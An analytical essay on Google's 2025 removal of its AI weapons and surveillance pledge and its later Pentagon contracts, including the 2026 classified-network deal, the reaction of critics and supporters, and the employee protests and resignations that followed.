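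Reporters looked for other motives. AFP noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration, and the Post reported that Google was among those that gave the inauguration committee a million dollars. William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy team who had helped organise the Maven protests, told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that the company had been under intense pressure for years to win military contracts (*Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*). A wish to bid for military contracts without the old limits would explain the deletion more simply than the published reasons do, though none of this proves why Google acted when it did.

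Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed", and that the benefits still had to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm". He was right if he meant the benefit-risk test, but if he meant the intention not to build weapons, it is hard to see why Google removed the sentence that expressed it. His earlier commitments had been stricter. In a 2015 interview he said that the terms of Google's purchase of DeepMind ruled out military and surveillance uses of its technology, which supports TIME's later account of the sale. In 2018, according to Olson, he joined more than 2,400 people in the field in pledging not to work on autonomous weapons. In April 2025, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reported that "that pledge is no more", referring to the DeepMind condition.

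### The critics of the revision

In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), Human Rights Watch objects above all to the loss of fixed limits. It argues that AI is sometimes "simply too risky to use" and that a promise to "align with" human rights means little when Google does not explain how. The title overstates the evidence, because Google had dropped its pledge not to make weapons but had not said that it would make any. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that Google "will probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" and that it was erasing the work of many people who had argued for restraint from inside the company.

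Olson was more concerned with how AI would change war. Automated systems could respond to one another faster than diplomats can intervene, she wrote, and leaders who believe in a "clean" automated war may be more willing to start one. Earlier technology made armies more powerful, but AI can change who or what decides to kill. This is an argument against autonomous weapons in particular, whereas Google's weapons clause had covered much more.

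Some critics did not think the public had lost much. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who teaches at the University of California at San Diego, told the Post that the original principles had also invoked international law, and that the American state had "routinely" broken those limits. She saw the episode as a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, was not surprised, since Google already sold cloud services to the US military. She told Computer Weekly she was worried that the company felt able to make the change publicly without fearing much of a backlash.

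In a partial answer to Irani, Human Rights Watch said it was unsure how closely Google had followed the old principles, but that staff had at least been able to cite them. Workers did so in September 2022, when they and Palestinian activists called on Google to leave Project Nimbus. Google stayed, but the citation obliged it to explain publicly which workloads the contract was for. The 2025 text contains nothing as specific for employees to quote.

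Most of these critics concluded that companies should not set the limits at all. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both called for binding law, and Amnesty also wanted Google to restore its commitments. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked Google to honour its earlier promises. It stressed that Trump had just revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, so a voluntary safeguard was disappearing along with an official one. Olson proposed rules that would require a human to oversee every military AI system, forbid weapons that select targets without human approval, and open the systems to audit.

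Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, sought a fuller explanation from Pichai in a letter of 19 February (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked why Google had removed the limits and whether it was already developing anything that could count as a weapon. They also asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any project that conflicted with the 2018 principles. Such a commitment would have required consultation on projects that the old exclusions had banned.

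### Those who welcomed it

Andrew Ng, who founded Google's AI research group Google Brain and later left the company, said two days after the deletion that he was "very glad" Google had dropped the pledge. He gave two reasons to an audience made up largely of veterans in San Francisco, according to TechCrunch's *Andrew Ng is 'very glad' Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*. He said soldiers risk their lives to protect everyone else, so he could not understand how an American company could refuse to help them. He also argued that America's safety depends on keeping up with China technologically, and said AI drones are going to "completely revolutionize the battlefield".

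The first argument describes Google unfairly, because the 2018 principles promised soldiers many kinds of help. It is stronger as an argument about weapons. If a democracy may defend itself by force, somebody has to make its weapons, and it is not obvious why engineers who benefit from those weapons should be excused from making them. The DeepLearning.AI article argues, in more measured terms, that democratic nations have a right to defend themselves and that refusing to engage with military AI "doesn't make the risks go away". While Google stayed out, contractors such as Anduril, Palantir and Northrop Grumman did the work.

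Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, gave the Post a less emphatic defence. He said that AI and robotics matter more and more to the US military, that the government has worked with technology companies on how to use them responsibly, and that it "makes sense" for Google's policy to reflect that. Horowitz was relying on the state for the restraint that Google had given up. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty also wanted the state to impose restraint, but through laws that did not yet exist.

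In these remarks, neither Ng nor Horowitz defended removing the surveillance clause or the human rights exclusion, so their arguments support a narrower revision than the one Google made.

### The rules that remain

Hassabis and Manyika noted that Google still had product policies and terms of use. These bind customers, whereas the exclusions bound Google, and they concern legality more than weapons. In October 2026, Google's Acceptable Use Policy for its cloud prohibited "illegal activity", including "terrorism or violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". Because the policy lists violence as a kind of illegal activity, the natural reading is that a lawful air strike does not break the rule. Nor does the clause replace the pledge, since it was already in the policy two years before the revision (Google, 2023). The policy mentions weapons once, in the section on Google Maps,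 which bars customers from assisting the use of weapons if that use would probably be unlawful.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) looks tougher. It forbids content that facilitates violence, and it forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which on its face is stricter than the old surveillance clause. But it applies only to products that refer to it, and Google may make exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". This is the same weighing of harms against benefits that replaced the exclusions. Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, has published Google terms that go further, barring "High Risk Activities" and materials or activities subject to American arms-export rules. But a customer as large as the Pentagon can negotiate its own terms, as it did in 2026 for classified work.

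Google has not restored the exclusions. In December 2025, Google's *Our AI Principles* still contained the February 2025 commitments. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February 2026, says that the company continues to follow the principles it "updated last year". The report describes expert reviews before each launch and monitoring afterwards for misuse of "our consumer products", which do not include a military cloud. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind staff in London who were seeking union recognition asked the company in May 2026 to restore the weapons and surveillance commitments.

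## Military contracts after the pledge, 2025 and 2026

Google agreed to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon five months after it rewrote its AI Principles. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the contract on 14 July 2025, along with matching ones for Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time.

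In September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described over 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept had obtained by suing the government. The prototypes were meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas from "warfighting" and intelligence to logistics. All four contracts provided for the company and the Pentagon to share data with each other. They also scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to the AI Now Institute's page on the article. The government blacked out much of the text, so it is hard to tell what Google itself built. Still, prototypes for a military customer are closer to what the 2018 principles called "custom solutions" than to a product on general sale.

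In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for its own staff that initially ran on Gemini. The pledge's four exclusions would not have prevented Google from supplying the military with an office assistant of this kind. The service grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million a day by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

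### The extension to classified networks

The Pentagon also wanted Gemini for secret work. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), a memo of 9 January 2026 gave the Pentagon's AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent that spring trying to stop the company from agreeing. He quotes a New York Times report from March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 and they worried it might do so again.

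Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon in late April. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* dates the signing to Monday 27 April and describes the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* dates it to Tuesday. Time zones may explain the difference, since Turner recalls hearing the news from a chat group at 11.45 pm. On 1 May the Pentagon announced a set of agreements for AI on classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) counts eight companies, while AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) counts seven, including Google.

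### The reported terms

The full contract is not public. The Intercept has asked the government for Google's classified-network papers and in September was still waiting for them. What outsiders know comes mainly from the technology news site The Information, which relied on one anonymous source for the central phrase, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* pointed out on the first day. A Pentagon official then confirmed the "lawful use" wording to the Washington Examiner, in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The press has reported four main terms:

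- The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- The system "should not be used for" two things, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (a term that covers target selection), "without appropriate human oversight and control".

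The last term looks like a remnant of the old weapons and surveillance clauses, but it is much weaker. "Should not" is advice, whereas a prohibition would use "shall not" or "may not". Nobody has defined "appropriate". It is also unclear whether human oversight would make mass surveillance acceptable or matters only for weapons. The term covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not protect foreigners. It also implies that the Pentagon may use Gemini to help select targets as long as a person supervises.

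Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that he thinks the government can use Gemini for anything lawful and that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that prevents such use. OpenAI's contract seemed to him to include "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's has none. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Both opinions are subject to Bullock's caution that OpenAI has published only part of its contract and that other parts may undo the assurances.

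The difference between Google and OpenAI over safeguards may matter most in practice. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. The Intercept (2026) obtained a document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the final contract does not contain it. Google would have to help with a similar request under the reported terms of its contract.

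Anthropic refused "any lawful use" terms because it wanted explicit bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian" and blocked its enforcement, but Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers. Google therefore knew that refusing could cost it business. It also knew that the Pentagon could still get AI from OpenAI and xAI, which had already signed.

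### Google's defence

A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. The spokesperson said Google helps with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The spokesperson added that Google was giving access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" and remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. In a memo to staff, Google said that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to.

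Even the 2018 principles would mostly have allowed work in the listed areas, but these are only examples, and the reported contract does not confine the Pentagon to them. The appeal to industry standards is accurate in that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar terms by early May, but Google was one of the companies large enough to influence the standard.

Google says that it provides an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Turner reports that managers reassured staff with the phrase "only API access". With an ordinary API, the requests go to the supplier, which can check them for misuse. Turner guesses that for secret work Google installs the model on servers inside the military's own network, with no connection back to Google. He has no inside knowledge of the installation, but a network cut off from the public internet can hardly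 work any other way. API access in this setting means that Google is not designing a special product, but Google may still be unable to see how the standard one is used.

A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Beatrice Nolan conceded that today's large language models are too big and too slow to run inside something like a drone. But the researcher worried that companies that accept these terms now would find it hard to tighten them once the models are more capable.

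### The drone-swarm contest

Google withdrew from one military project on 11 February 2026, when it told the government it would not continue in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest. The contest was for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, turning a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions for the aircraft. Google had entered and advanced before it withdrew, officially citing a lack of "resourcing". According to company records seen by Bloomberg, the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Bloomberg broke the story on the day the classified agreement became known.

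Both explanations could be true, but the records are better evidence than a polite excuse to a customer. If Bloomberg is right, Google's reviewers can still stop a military project without a list of forbidden applications, which counts against critics who think the 2025 principles permit everything. Turner agreed, writing that Google apparently has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes". But because Google gave the government a different reason, it avoided creating a public precedent that staff could cite when objecting to the next such project.

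### Both projects under the 2018 text

The weapons clause would probably have barred the swarm work, because Google would have been building a control system for a single military customer to direct drones in war. The project would have had a good chance of passing only if the drones were unarmed. A voice command in an armed swarm moves the weapon, whereas Maven's software sorted footage for people to look at later. The argument that the drones might only scout, or that software that recognizes the word "left" is harmless in itself, is therefore weaker than the similar argument Maven's defenders made about software that labels objects in video. Google entered the contest under the 2025 text, did well, and then decided not to continue, but under the 2018 text it arguably should not have entered at all.

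The classified agreement is harder to judge. Hundreds of millions of people use Gemini to write emails and code, so its principal purpose is plainly not injury. Under the permissive reading of the clause, that is enough to allow the agreement. The strict reading relies on the words "or implementation". Classified networks are used for mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and the contract mentions target selection. If an officer uses Gemini to choose bombing targets, that use directly facilitates injury. But the agreement covers many uses, most of them presumably routine, and the clause gives no method for deciding which ones count.

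The duty to adjust safety settings makes the strict reading somewhat more plausible. If Gemini refused to help plan a strike and Google relaxed the filter at the Pentagon's request, Google would have adapted its product to that purpose and could no longer say that it had merely sold what everyone else buys. The contract's history also supports this reading. If the contract Google amended in April was the 2025 prototype agreement, as Biddle's account suggests, then Google supplied the general-purpose model as part of a larger project to build tools for the military.

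The other exclusions would have raised problems too. "Lawful" in the contract presumably means lawful under American law as the government interprets it. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system analyse it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans. Whether this violates "internationally accepted norms", the test in the surveillance clause, has always depended on which norm is applied. Turner reminded colleagues in February that the Pentagon also considered its killing of more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela to be legal. The 2018 exclusion for technologies whose purpose contravenes international law would have required Google to judge such questions itself, but under the reported terms its judgment has no effect.

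The 2018 wording might therefore have allowed the agreement, but Google's conduct that year suggests that it would not have signed it then. Google stayed out of JEDI partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, and it has even less assurance about a network that it cannot see into. This lack of visibility is also a problem for the benefit-risk test. Turner asks how anyone can weigh benefits against harms without knowing what the "lawful purposes" will be. Google could estimate the benefits and harms of the agreement as a whole in advance, but it cannot correct the estimate later.

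### Hassabis's claim that nothing changed

Turner's essay says Demis Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". His words in an April 2025 TIME interview were "Nothing's changed about our principles." He was answering a question about whether he had compromised on military use. The interview took place a year before the classified agreement, so he was referring to the February 2025 revision and could not have been defending the later contract.

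Hassabis's claim is false as a statement about the texts. Google had deleted the four exclusions, and a few sentences earlier he had told TIME that "we've updated things recently". He explained that the "fundamental thing" about the principles had always been to weigh the benefits, which must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Both versions contain that test, but in 2018 three of the four exclusions applied whatever the benefits, so he was describing half of the old principles as if it were the whole. He also said that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". The new version still mentions both, but it no longer contains the prohibition.

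In the same answer, Hassabis separated "commoditized" AI, which anyone can get, from "bespoke" work. He said Google planned to focus its bespoke work on things it was uniquely suited to, "like cyber defense and biosecurity". This is more specific than anything in the 2025 principles, but Google's work over the next year did not fit it well. Three months later Google signed the prototype contract, whose stated uses included warfighting, and it later advanced in a contest to steer drone swarms. Hassabis gave the same two examples when he told a DeepMind staff meeting that he was comfortable with Google's position, according to TechSpot. He stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, Fortune reported.

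### The staff who objected

On 27 April, just before the agreement became public, employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that this was "the only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and other harms, because such uses could occur on classified systems without Google's knowledge. The Next Web first reported more than 560 signatories, then more than 580, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents. The Washington Examiner reported more than 600 on 28 April, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan put the total at around 1,000 by 4 May.

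Google kept the contract, whereas in 2018 it had let Maven lapse after a protest about four times as large. The size of the protests only partly explains the difference. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told the Fortune reporter that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise, and that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. Some staff did not know about the agreement because Google never announced it internally.

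Turner had doubted that a petition would move Pichai but thought that the departure of one or two irreplaceable people might, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. He also wrote a 25-page proposal, *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI Contracts*. It would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist and with two seats for Google Cloud, would have advised on contracts. Its reviews could have delayed a contract by no more than ten days. Management could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have disclosed each case.

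This fairly modest plan would have given Google's leaders a reason to hesitate without taking the decision away from them. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the contract language, but he thinks Google could then have walked away, and might have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Hassabis sent Turner to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment.

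Turner left on 9 June, according to his article *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, and published the long essay on 15 July. In it he argues that Hassabis's "seat at the table" had not produced one binding provision in the contract. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist then still at DeepMind, independently reached the same conclusion in an essay titled "Trust is not Governance". Neither can know what Google's leaders said to each other in private, and someone may have averted worse terms, though the published wording gives little sign of it. Dean had also left Google by early August, but Turner notes that nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon.

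René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, also left, openly citing the contracts. Collins (2026) reported on 12 June, in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, that he said management had "lost its moral compass" and that leaving had become "unavoidable". In May, DeepMind staff in London had asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, because they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, wrote that theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory anywhere.

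More people left in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She had used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the classified agreement became known. In her resignation letter she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and she told Biddle that the technology made it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned from DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that they considered the oversight of military uses inadequate and said colleagues kept quiet for fear of damaging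 their careers.
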